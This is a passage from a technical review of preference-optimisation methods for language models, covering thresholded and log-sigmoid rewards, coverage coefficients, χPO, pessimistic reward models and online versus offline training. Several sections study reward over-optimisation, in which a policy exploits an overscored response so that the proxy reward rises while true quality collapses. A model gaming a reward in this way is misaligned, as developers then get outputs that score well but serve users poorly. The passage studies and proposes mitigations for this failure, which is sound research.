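Errors in the score matter most near the cut-off. Suppose the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a cut-off of 2, which is C's true score, C passes half the time, D 98% of the time and B only 2%. A tiny error in C's score can change its reward by a full point. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 raises C's pass rate to 84%, but also raises B's to 16%. Leaving out responses close to the cut-off avoids many of these errors but leaves less data.

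Thresholding makes errors harmless when scores are far from the cut-off. If the reward model wrongly gave D a score of 6, the full-score method at β = 1 would multiply D's weight by another factor of 20, but the thresholded reward would still be 1.

### Log-sigmoid rewards as a middle course

Ramasubramanian and colleagues use the fact that an expected reward is a sum over thresholds. In the running example, a response earns one point for each of the thresholds 1, 2 and 3 that it reaches. A single cut-off keeps one of these points and discards the other two. Any increasing transformation of the score keeps all three but can change how much each one counts.

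The log-sigmoid transformation replaces the score r with log σ(r − c), where c is roughly the score at which a response becomes acceptable. Far below c, the new reward rises one for one with the score. Far above c, it levels off just below zero, so improving a good response to an excellent one adds little reward. With c = 1.5, the reward rises by 0.73 from A to B, 0.50 from B to C and 0.27 from C to D.

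With log σ(r − c) as the reward, the optimum at β = 1 is the reference policy conditioned on approval by a noisy rater who approves with probability σ(r − c), because exp(log σ(r − c)) = σ(r − c). At β = 0.5, two independent raters must both approve, and at β = 0.1, ten must.

| Probability of C and D | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.31 and 0.43 | 0.20 and 0.75 | 0.0001 and 0.9999 |
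| Log-sigmoid, c = 1.5 | 0.32 and 0.21 | 0.39 and 0.33 | 0.12 and 0.88 |
| Threshold at 2 | 0.36 and 0.18 | 0.51 and 0.25 | 0.67 and 0.33 |

The three rewards have different ranges, so the same β is not equally strict in each row. The ranges do not explain the difference in the limit, though. As β approaches 0, D gets all the probability under the log-sigmoid reward, but never under the threshold. The log-sigmoid transformation limits the effect of extreme high scores, such as a mistaken 6 for D, without erasing the order of the responses. It still needs a sensible c, and a single c for all prompts is as doubtful as a global cut-off because of the reward model's zero point. It also does not limit extreme low scores.

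Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a different compromise for KTO, which is to label responses using a cut-off but give more weight to those whose scores are further from it. With a cut-off of 1.5 and weights equal to the distance from it, D would count three times as much as C. At small β, D would then get a probability of about 0.6 instead of one third.

### Direct tests of thresholding

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on UltraFeedback. They trained DRO-V on the full ratings, normalised across the dataset, and KTO only on good and bad labels, which they assigned by comparing each rating with its minibatch average. DRO-V won 63.4% of direct comparisons at the smaller model size and 57.5% at the larger one.

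That cut-off puts KTO at a disadvantage. A minibatch held 32 examples, generally from different prompts, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt could count as good and a fine answer to a hard prompt as bad. The average also varies between batches. If the ratings are roughly normal, about one in seven lies within one standard error of the cut-off, so its label could easily change from batch to batch.

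The two methods also differ in their losses, and DRO-V has a separate value network. Richemond and colleagues tuned β for KTO but not for DRO-V. The best of the three values they tried for KTO, 5.0, was the largest, so a higher one might have worked better. The result favours DRO-V as a complete method. Running DRO-V on thresholded ratings would show how much of its lead comes from the full scores, but they do not report such a run.

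Ramasubramanian and colleagues isolate the effect of thresholding much better, although their experiment is online and uses images. A network predicts a box around an object in a photograph, and the reward is the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Their method, TailRL, maximises the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. With a 0/1 reward, TailRL is identical to MaxRL, so they could compare TailRL on the continuous overlap with MaxRL on the overlap thresholded at 0.5 or 0.75, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the approximate share of photographs on which the trained network's box exceeded each level of overlap.

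| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Cut at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Cut at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Thresholding the reward at 0.5 did not hurt results at or below that cut-off, but it hurt them a great deal above it. Sampling more boxes per photograph did not help, because the thresholded reward is the same for a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one.

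The reward in this test is exact, so a cut-off can only remove useful information. With a learned reward model, a cut-off could also remove errors in the score differences between high-scoring responses. The objective also has no KL penalty, so nothing keeps the policy close to the reference's proportions among good boxes. The continuous reward alone was not enough for good results, since GRPO and RLOO, which maximise the expected overlap, also received it and did worse than TailRL.

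### When a threshold makes sense

Thresholding loses nothing when the outcome is binary. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and a program that fails a required test may be useless however many others it passes. The main risk is then that the policy collapses onto a few correct answers, which is a reason not to set β too low. If partial success has value, as in QRPO's LeetCode experiment, the share of tests passed is a better reward than a pass-or-fail score.

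Even when the only feedback is thumbs-up or thumbs-down, there is still a choice of loss. Cross-entropy suits clicks from many users whose disagreements reflect quality, while KTO's majority rule is safer if many clicks are careless or mistaken. When comparisons are available, Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proposed KTO, expect DPO to do better if the preferences contain little noise and few contradictions.

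The case for thresholding a continuous proxy score is narrower, and it is strongest when the reward model can tell acceptable responses from unacceptable ones but ranks the acceptable ones poorly. A developer can check this by comparing the model's rankings with human judgements separately above and below the proposed cut-off. If the rankings above the cut-off are little better than chance, thresholding mostly removes noise. If they are reliable, the box-drawing experiment roughly indicates how much quality would be lost.

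## What goes wrong when the proxy reward errs or the data are thin?

Offline training on proxy scores can fail because the reward model scores some responses wrongly, in which case even perfect optimisation pursues the wrong target. It can also fail because the stored responses omit much of what the trained policy will produce, which leaves part of the policy's behaviour undetermined even if every score is correct. Reward models err where their training data contain few comparisons, whereas policies drift where their separate set of scored responses is sparse. DPO learns from a single set of comparisons, so a gap in that set causes both problems.

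### How one overscored response takes over

The running example now has a fifth response, E. The reference policy gives it a probability of 0.001, taken from A. E is as bad as A, with a true score of 0, but the reward model was trained on nothing like it and scores it 6. All the other scores are correct. The table shows the exact optimum of the RLHF objective for these proxy scores.

| | Probability of E | Average proxy score | Average true score | KL from reference | Coverage coefficient |
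|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| β = 2 | 0.011 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| β = 1 | 0.079 | 2.39 | 1.92 | 0.76 | 8.3 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.751 | 5.18 | 0.67 | 4.98 | 565 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.999 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 6.90 | 999 |

As β falls, the true score peaks at about 1.93 near β = 0.9 and then collapses, while the proxy score keeps rising. E's rarity does little to prevent this. E is 100 times rarer than D but scores 3 points more on the proxy, so it becomes more likely than D once β falls below 3/log(100), or about 0.65. If E were a million times rarer than D, that threshold would only drop to 0.22.

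If the stored data don't contain E, offline training never uses its mistaken score. The policy may still drift towards E, as it can towards any response outside the data.

### Coverage, and why the KL penalty misses the danger

The last column of the table measures how poorly the reference policy's responses represent those of the trained policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define this coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient, as

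$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. It is 1 for the reference policy, 10 for a policy that always answers D and 1,000 for one that always answers E. REBEL's bound used the largest ratio between two distributions. This coefficient averages the ratio, so it is never larger than that maximum.

The coefficient matters because it limits how far an error in the reward model can spread. Suppose the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

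$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)\big]\Big|\le\sqrt{C^{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and r the true one. In the example, ε² is only 0.001 × 6² = 0.036, so the reward model would look excellent on a test set drawn from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the bound on the gap between proxy and true score is 4.51, and the actual gap is also 4.51.

The KL divergence averages the *logarithm* of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly. Making E ten times rarer would add only about 1.7 to the KL divergence from moving three quarters of the probability onto it, but would multiply the coverage coefficient by about ten. A rarer response also contributes less to the reward model's training loss, so a large error on it is more likely to go unnoticed, yet the KL penalty for favouring that response is only slightly larger.

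### Charging for poor coverage directly

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C^π − 1)/2, where C^π is the coverage coefficient. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy therefore increases linearly with C^π.

A pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the algebra behind DPO. Huang and colleagues therefore keep a KL term as well. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). At the optimum of the combined objective, the score equals β(z + log z) plus a constant for each prompt, where the ordinary RLHF optimum has β log z. Their method, χPO, makes the same substitution in the DPO loss:

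$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\mathrm{PO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big)\Big]$$

It also clips the difference inside σ to a fixed range. For scores between 0 and R, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). With the combined penalty, the limit is about 1 + R/β.

In the example, the exact optimum of the combined objective at β = 0.5 gives E a probability of 0.008 and has an average true score of 1.94. At β = 0.1, E gets only 0.037 and the average true score rises to 2.75, which the KL penalty alone doesn't achieve at any value of β. But E gets nearly all the probability once β drops below about 0.003.

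Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons of responses from the reference policy, the true expected reward of χPO's policy falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. C is the comparison policy's coverage coefficient, |Π| counts the candidate policies, and V bounds the range of the implicit rewards. The term βC is the cost of caution, and the last term is the cost of trusting the data too much.

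C depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. If the data cover some good policy well, χPO does nearly as well as that policy, even if the data cover other policies badly. Theorists call this single-policy concentrability. Guarantees for DPO instead depend on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen, such as one that always answers E.

The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimum exactly. The amount of data required is also far from practical. With scores from 0 to 3, e^(2R) is about 400, so the data requirement includes a factor of about 160,000. The best β depends on C, which is not known in advance, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data. Like SquaredPO, χPO does not optimise the RLHF objective as defined here.

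### Over-optimisation in practice

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the usual way to measure this failure. The experimenters used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to label the training data for a smaller proxy. They then optimised against the proxy and tracked the gold score, which followed smooth curves whose coefficients changed predictably with the size of the proxy.

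DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, so it wasn't obvious that it would fail in the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method and model size. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

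Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and deteriorated almost immediately, while IPO with the largest model showed little or no decline. The scaling study fitted the win rates with the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

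$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where a and b are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the data don't single out this formula.

Neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly correlated strongly with the win rate, so a developer can't use them to find the peak and needs an outside judge. A length penalty changed the curves but did not remove the decline. In a toy problem with short sequences and a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, which is consistent with missing coverage being the cause.

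*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) reports the same problem in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on summaries labelled by a gold reward model. At β = 0.01, DPO's performance peaked after 30–40% of training and then declined. Adding a supervised term or a length penalty did not prevent the decline, but χPO largely did.

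### Being pessimistic about the reward

Another approach keeps the KL penalty and distrusts the scores. Fisch and colleagues define a set of plausible reward models and choose the policy whose worst-case improvement over the reference is largest:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

Suppose one reward model scores E at 6, another scores it at 0, and they agree on everything else. The exact solution leaves E at its reference probability of 0.001. Raising that probability would reduce the improvement measured by the second model, and lowering it would reduce the improvement measured by the first. The probabilities of A to D still change much as before.

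Each reward model in the set has a corresponding tilted distribution, and Fisch and colleagues show that the solution is the one with the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference. This requires the set to include weighted averages of its members, like the one that scores E at about 2 here. Their practical loss applies the d-DPO regression to whichever reward model best fits the policy's current implicit rewards and adds a forward KL term, KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

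Pessimism doesn't help if the set of reward models contains no accurate one, and the policy can hardly change if the set contains too many models. In the summarisation tests with a length bias, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets with different shares of long winners, so the models disagreed about length, the source of the error. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no gain. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the training pairs, a single reward model did best. On ordinary helpfulness data, the ensemble won 49.7% of comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. The method needs several reward models and several scores per response, and it works best when the user already suspects what the error is.

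*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces VPO, which penalises a reward model for implying that high values of the RLHF objective are achievable. Among reward models that fit the comparisons equally well, VPO therefore selects the least optimistic, without having to build a set of reward models.

The penalty depends on the scores' arbitrary zero point, so Cen and colleagues require the average score under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero. The best achievable objective value then equals −β times the calibration policy's average of log(π/π_ref), and the offline loss becomes

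$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is DPO plus supervised training on the calibration policy's responses. If that policy is the reference and no comparison involves E, the extra term again settles E at its reference probability.

VPO adds little computation, but its guarantee is narrow. Cen and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each response. With N comparisons, the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, provided the data cover the optimal policy. Huang and colleagues object that general guarantees for DPO with a supervised term require a convex set of policies, meaning roughly that any blend of two allowed policies is also allowed. Neural networks with a fixed architecture don't meet this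 requirement, and Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity the approach can fail even when the data cover a good policy. In simulated problems with 10 or 50 possible responses, VPO came closer to the optimum than the same procedure without the penalty.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeatedly tests it for weak points. For each prompt, the starting policy generates 64 responses, and PET selects the one the reward model scores highest. Training then lowers that response's score relative to an ordinary response from the reference. A second term keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons, so a response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

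Xu and colleagues tested the result on summaries with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using PPO with and without a KL penalty. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | KL reached | Without KL penalty | KL reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

PET prevented the collapse that follows when PPO optimises an ordinary reward model without a KL penalty. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself. But the best PET result beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points, so the penalty worked almost as well on this task.

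PET can correct only the errors that appear in its samples. E would appear in about 6% of batches of 64, but a response with a probability of one in a billion would practically never appear, although PPO might still reach it. Only the human comparisons are fixed, since both PET and PPO generate new responses. The pessimistic scores could also be used in an offline regression, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

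### Reweighting the stored pairs

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty implicit in DPO. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the squared difference between the two log-ratios. This term's average gradient matches that of the KL penalty only on responses sampled from the current policy, as with the squared term in DRO-V's update. On stored responses, the term can shift probability towards responses outside the data as the policy moves away from the reference.

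Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\;w_{\max}\right)$$

Without the cap, these importance weights make each stored pair count as often as the current policy would produce it. At the β = 1 optimum of the original four-response example, the weight would be 6.7 for the pair C and D and 0.12 for the pair A and B.

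DPO already computes all of these probabilities, so the correction adds almost no computation. It requires data from the reference policy, or from another policy whose probabilities are known. For long responses, the ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens and can take extreme values. The best cap on this ratio in the experiments was about 2.7, so the corrected loss is still far from the true on-policy average.

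The method may succeed mainly because it acts like early stopping. As training lowers the probability of the stored responses, their weights shrink and the updates approach zero. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this effect. At β = 0.01, where DPO deteriorated, their version's KL divergence levelled off at about 30 and it kept its win rate. The method still provides no way to judge whether a response outside the data is good.

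Two sets of experiments compare the remedies at more ordinary settings. The first two columns below come from Nguyen and colleagues, who used β = 0.05, and the last two from Xu and colleagues. The figures are win rates, except those for film reviews, which show the likelihood of positive sentiment.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
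| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 38.8% | 95.0% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 66.5% | 5.8% | 34.0% | 93.5% |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 39.2% | 92.8% |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0% | 6.3% | – | – |
| PET, then PPO | – | – | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Each method does well in the tests of the paper that proposed it. The supervised term, which is close to VPO, did no better than DPO anywhere, and χPO's results were mixed despite its stronger guarantee. These remedies matter most when β is small or training runs long. A developer who can use a trustworthy judge to tune β and decide when to stop training may gain little from them.

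### How much data does offline learning need?

Theory gives some idea of when pessimism is necessary. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, reviews results for the simplest setting, where each decision is a single choice and the data record noisy scores for responses from the reference policy. Ji and colleagues (2026) showed that the number of samples needed there grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

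$$\frac{K\,C}{\epsilon\,\max(\epsilon,\beta)}$$

K is the number of distinct prompt–response pairs, C is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability of a response to the reference policy's, and ϵ is the acceptable shortfall in the RLHF objective.

When ϵ is smaller than β, halving the shortfall takes twice as much data, compared with four times as much without the KL penalty. This is because the shortfall equals β times the KL divergence from the optimal policy, and for small errors in the scores, that divergence grows with the square of the error. A smaller β reduces this benefit and usually also raises C.

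Liu extends the analysis to a series of decisions with random outcomes between them, such as a conversation with unpredictable user replies. With an effective length of H steps, the worst cases need a further factor of H³. Liu also gives a pessimistic algorithm that matches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, when β is at least 1.4H.

Greedy learning, which treats the estimated scores as correct and applies only the KL penalty, can fail badly when β is small and the data contain many rarely seen responses. Among thousands of responses seen once each, some will have high scores by luck, and each can then cause the same problem as E. Liu proves that greedy learning can lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward in such cases, even when the data cover the optimal policy well. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this by lowering scores more for responses that appear less often in the data.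 A language model almost never produces the same long response twice, so the algorithm would need another measure of uncertainty there.

Other results favour greedy learning. Liu notes that Wu and colleagues (2025) proved it sufficient for single decisions learned from preferences, but their result includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by β. For scores from 0 to 3, this factor, exp(3/β), is about 20 at β = 1 and 10^13 at β = 0.1. Greedy learning is therefore safest when β is large enough to keep the policy near its data.

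Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, sets an easier goal: identifying the best response without recovering the whole distribution. In the running example, a reward model that ranks D first succeeds, even if it gets every score gap wrong. Kang proves that the expected loss under this standard falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reaching a loss of ϵ takes on the order of log(1/ϵ) comparisons, compared with 1/ϵ for recovering the whole policy.

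The proof assumes that the class of reward models contains the true one, that the class is not too rich, and that training finds exactly the model in the class that best fits the data. Every reward model in the class must also score its highest-scoring response above all others by some fixed margin. In Kang's offline simulation, which had six possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, the loss did fall quickly within 1,000 comparisons.

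Rewards for rare responses are much harder to learn. The exponential rate depends on how clearly the comparisons show that a response has wrongly been ranked highest, and E would appear in only about 0.2% of pairs. A reward model that is wrong only about E therefore fits the data almost as well as the true reward, so the exponential decline may become useful only after an enormous number of comparisons.

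## Do online methods beat offline ones on the same proxy reward, and why?

In most controlled comparisons, online training produces a better model than offline training because it scores the policy's own new responses as the policy changes, which offline training never does. This advantage depends on the quality of the scores, and online training can do worse than offline training if the reward model is weak.

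### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The early studies *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (both 2024) compared offline DPO with online PPO and favoured PPO. But PPO also uses a different loss and a value network, so these results don't show how much online sampling helped. Sun and colleagues object more generally to training on existing preference datasets and testing on public benchmarks, because improvement on one may not show up on the other. In their trial run, the average score from the judge that had labelled the training data rose clearly during training, while MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a trend.

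A cleaner test keeps the loss the same, changes only the source of the responses, and gives both sides the same information. One option is to start both sides from the same preference dataset, which the online side uses to train a reward model. This matches the position of a developer who has only human comparisons. Another is to give both sides the same reward model, which scores stored responses for the offline side and new responses for the online side, so any gap comes from the sampling.

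Using the same β does not guarantee the same KL divergence, because an offline loss acts only on stored responses and training usually stops well short of the optimum. A fair test therefore compares quality at each level of KL divergence. Compute is harder to equalise, because an online run also has to generate and score responses for the same number of gradient steps. Most of the studies below allow online runs this extra compute.

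### Why any gap is surprising

New responses scored by a fixed reward model contain no new human judgement, so it is not obvious why generating them should help.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses the data processing inequality to show why an advantage for online methods is puzzling. Under this inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. Training a reward model on comparisons can therefore only lose information about what people want, and sampling from the policy cannot restore it.

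The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same set of optimal policies. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be able to represent the same functions, training must find the exact best fit, and the network must be able to represent that fit. DPO's loss has the same form as the reward model's, so both methods select the same reward functions. The reinforcement learning stage only converts the selected function into its optimal policy.

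This result doesn't depend on coverage. If the data compare only A and B, many solutions fit equally well, including bad ones, but they are the same solutions for both methods. Any gap in practice must therefore come from one of the result's conditions failing, for example because one kind of model is easier to learn than the other.

### The Google DeepMind experiments

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues ran the best-known controlled test of online against offline methods. They used four public preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's two sets of dialogues (helpfulness and harmlessness), and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter T5X model, trained on the original comparisons, relabelled all the pairs and served as the "golden" judge in place of people.

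Both methods minimised the IPO loss. The offline method trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online method first trained a preference model on the same pairs, then sampled two responses to each prompt from the current policy and used the preference model to choose the winner. The policy and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

The tuning favoured the offline methods, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths but used a single setting online. The golden judge compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline policy trained online with the same judge.

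Win rates for both online and offline training rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The study then tested five possible explanations for the difference.

Responses seem to help most when the policy trains on them at about the stage of training that produced them. To test whether online training wins because it sees more varied responses, researchers trained offline on every pair that an online run had generated. They shuffled the pairs first, because training on them in their original order would reproduce the online run. On most datasets, the shuffled data barely improved on ordinary offline training, though on Chatbot Arena it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no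 harm, but results deteriorated sharply as the order became more random.

Low-quality data were another possible explanation. To test this, the experimenters replaced the stored responses with pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the golden judge label them. The offline policy improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far worse than the policy that generated its training data. This fits a known weakness of losses defined on the gap between two responses, which don't teach the policy that both responses in a pair are good.

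The third explanation was that preference models are better than policies at telling good responses from bad ones. Preference models did classify more accurately, getting about 70% to 90% of their training pairs right, while offline policies, judged by their implicit rewards, peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy on stored pairs is a poor guide to how well it generates responses. Among offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, and the online policies generated better responses despite classifying fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly.

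Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with supervised training on the winner of each pair, which has no term that lowers the probability of the loser. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, offline training on the shuffled online data matched the online results, so having the right responses was enough for imitation, even though the order of the data had mattered for IPO's comparison-based loss.

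Increasing the policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters, with the same preference model, did not remove the gap either. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and offline training on shuffled online data narrowed considerably. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed much more slowly.

A final experiment varied the source of the stored pairs. Results were best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from a late one gave a wider difference in quality but worse results. Responses from the starting policy are on-policy when training begins, so the first updates resemble those of an online run. Anyone building an offline dataset can generate such responses with the starting model before training.

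The study is partly dated because it used small T5 models and public datasets from 2024 or earlier. It also did not equalise compute.

### When the reward model decides the result

Sun and colleagues used newer models and compared online training with access to the true judge against online training with only a reward model learned from the preference data. The DeepMind experiments did not make this comparison.

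The judge was Nemotron-4-340B, a large public reward model. The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on responses from a stronger model. The starting policy generated several responses to each of 120,000 prompts, and the judge's highest-scoring response was paired with a random one. The table gives win rates over the starting policy on held-out prompts of the same kind, as scored by the judge. "KL loss" and "squared loss" are the two regressions on score gaps described earlier. Their rows use four responses per prompt, and the online squared loss is equivalent to RLOO.

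| Method | Source of reward | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | true judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline SimPO | true judge | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| Offline KTO | true judge | 65.8% | 68.9% |
| Offline KL loss | true judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Offline squared loss | true judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Online KL loss | true judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online squared loss | true judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
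| Online KL loss | learned model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online squared loss | learned model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the true judge, online training beat offline training in all four matched comparisons, by 2.4 to 17.8 points. The choice of loss mattered about as much. At 70 billion parameters, offline DPO beat online training with the squared loss. The online squared loss was also less stable. Its KL divergence grew faster, and one run collapsed partway through. The 70-billion-parameter results come from single runs, so small differences there mean little.

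With the learned reward model, online training fell below every offline method. Its proxy reward kept rising while the true judge's score fell, which is over-optimisation. DPO is the fairest comparison because it used the same preference labels as the learned reward model. The two offline regressions used the judge's actual scores, which contain more information than preference labels.

Online training can reinforce bad answers that the reward model overrates, such as response E from the previous section. Even if the stored data omit E, an online run that samples four responses per prompt would at first produce it about once in 250 prompts, reward it, and then produce it more often.

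But this result is an exception. Tang and colleagues and, in the runs described below, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* both found that online training with a learned preference model still beat offline training. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model in the simplest way and left better methods to later work. The studies also differ in model size, data and loss, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the outcome. The comparison does show that online training needs a reward model that stays accurate on responses the policy has only just learned to give.

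### Does online sampling win through better coverage?

*The Importance of Online Data* explains the gap through the KL penalty. The KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so an offline loss can control it only if the stored data cover every response the policy might produce. Online RLHF estimates the penalty from new responses from the policy, so it can detect drift wherever it happens and needs weaker coverage from the preference data.

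Suppose E is missing from the data and an offline policy drifts until E has a probability of 10%. The offline loss does not measure this change. An online run would produce E in one response out of ten, and each time the KL penalty would subtract β × log(0.1/0.001), or about 4.6 at β = 1. If the reward model correctly scores E at 0, online training quickly lowers E's probability.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a closely related explanation for the DeepMind results, based on the weakness of DPO's implicit KL penalty on stored responses.

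*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tested a model that has to follow a strict output format. At low β, DPO-trained models failed to keep to the format, while GRPO-trained models kept to it 100% of the time even at β = 0. This fits the coverage argument, since DPO gave no direct signal about badly formatted responses outside its pairs. But GRPO's reward also explicitly penalised format errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

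Other evidence suggests that the KL penalty explains only part of the gap. As *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out, adding to DPO a KL penalty computed on new samples narrows the gap but doesn't close it. SimPO performs well without a reference policy. Online methods also outperform offline ones on some tasks where staying close to the reference policy matters little.

The shuffled-data experiment is weaker evidence against the coverage explanation than it first appears. The saved responses are those the online policy produced as it trained. An offline policy trained on them in a different order can change in different ways and start producing responses that the online run never did. The experiment shows that a wide range of stored responses is not enough to match online training, but it doesn't rule out that offline training does worse because it fails to stop the policy from drifting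 outside those responses.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a different argument, that coverage improves during training. As the policy gets closer to the optimum, its samples become more useful for locating it. In the running example, 19% of random pairs from the reference policy include D, and only 4% compare D with C. For pairs from the β = 1 optimum, the figures are 67% and 27%. Later batches therefore contain many more comparisons between the best responses.

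They prove that this effect can be large. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the features that matter to the optimum, and let R bound how far the optimal policy's parameters are from the starting ones. To find those parameters to within an error ε, the number of comparisons needed grows, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as

$$n_{\text{offline}}\gtrsim\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{online}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

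With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the offline formula gives 100,000 comparisons and the online one about 3,900. Both methods first need a number of comparisons proportional to C, because the starting policy has to produce some informative responses before it can improve. Online training needs that number once per round, over a small number of rounds, while offline training needs it again for every gain in precision.

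The proof covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to normalisation, with rewards within a fixed range relative to β. It also assumes that an exact judge labels every new batch. If the judge represents people, each batch brings new information about their preferences, so the theorem doesn't resolve the puzzle of the fixed dataset. If the judge is a reward model, the policy converges to what that model rewards. In that case, the theorem explains why online training optimises a proxy reward faster, but not why the result should be better by human standards.

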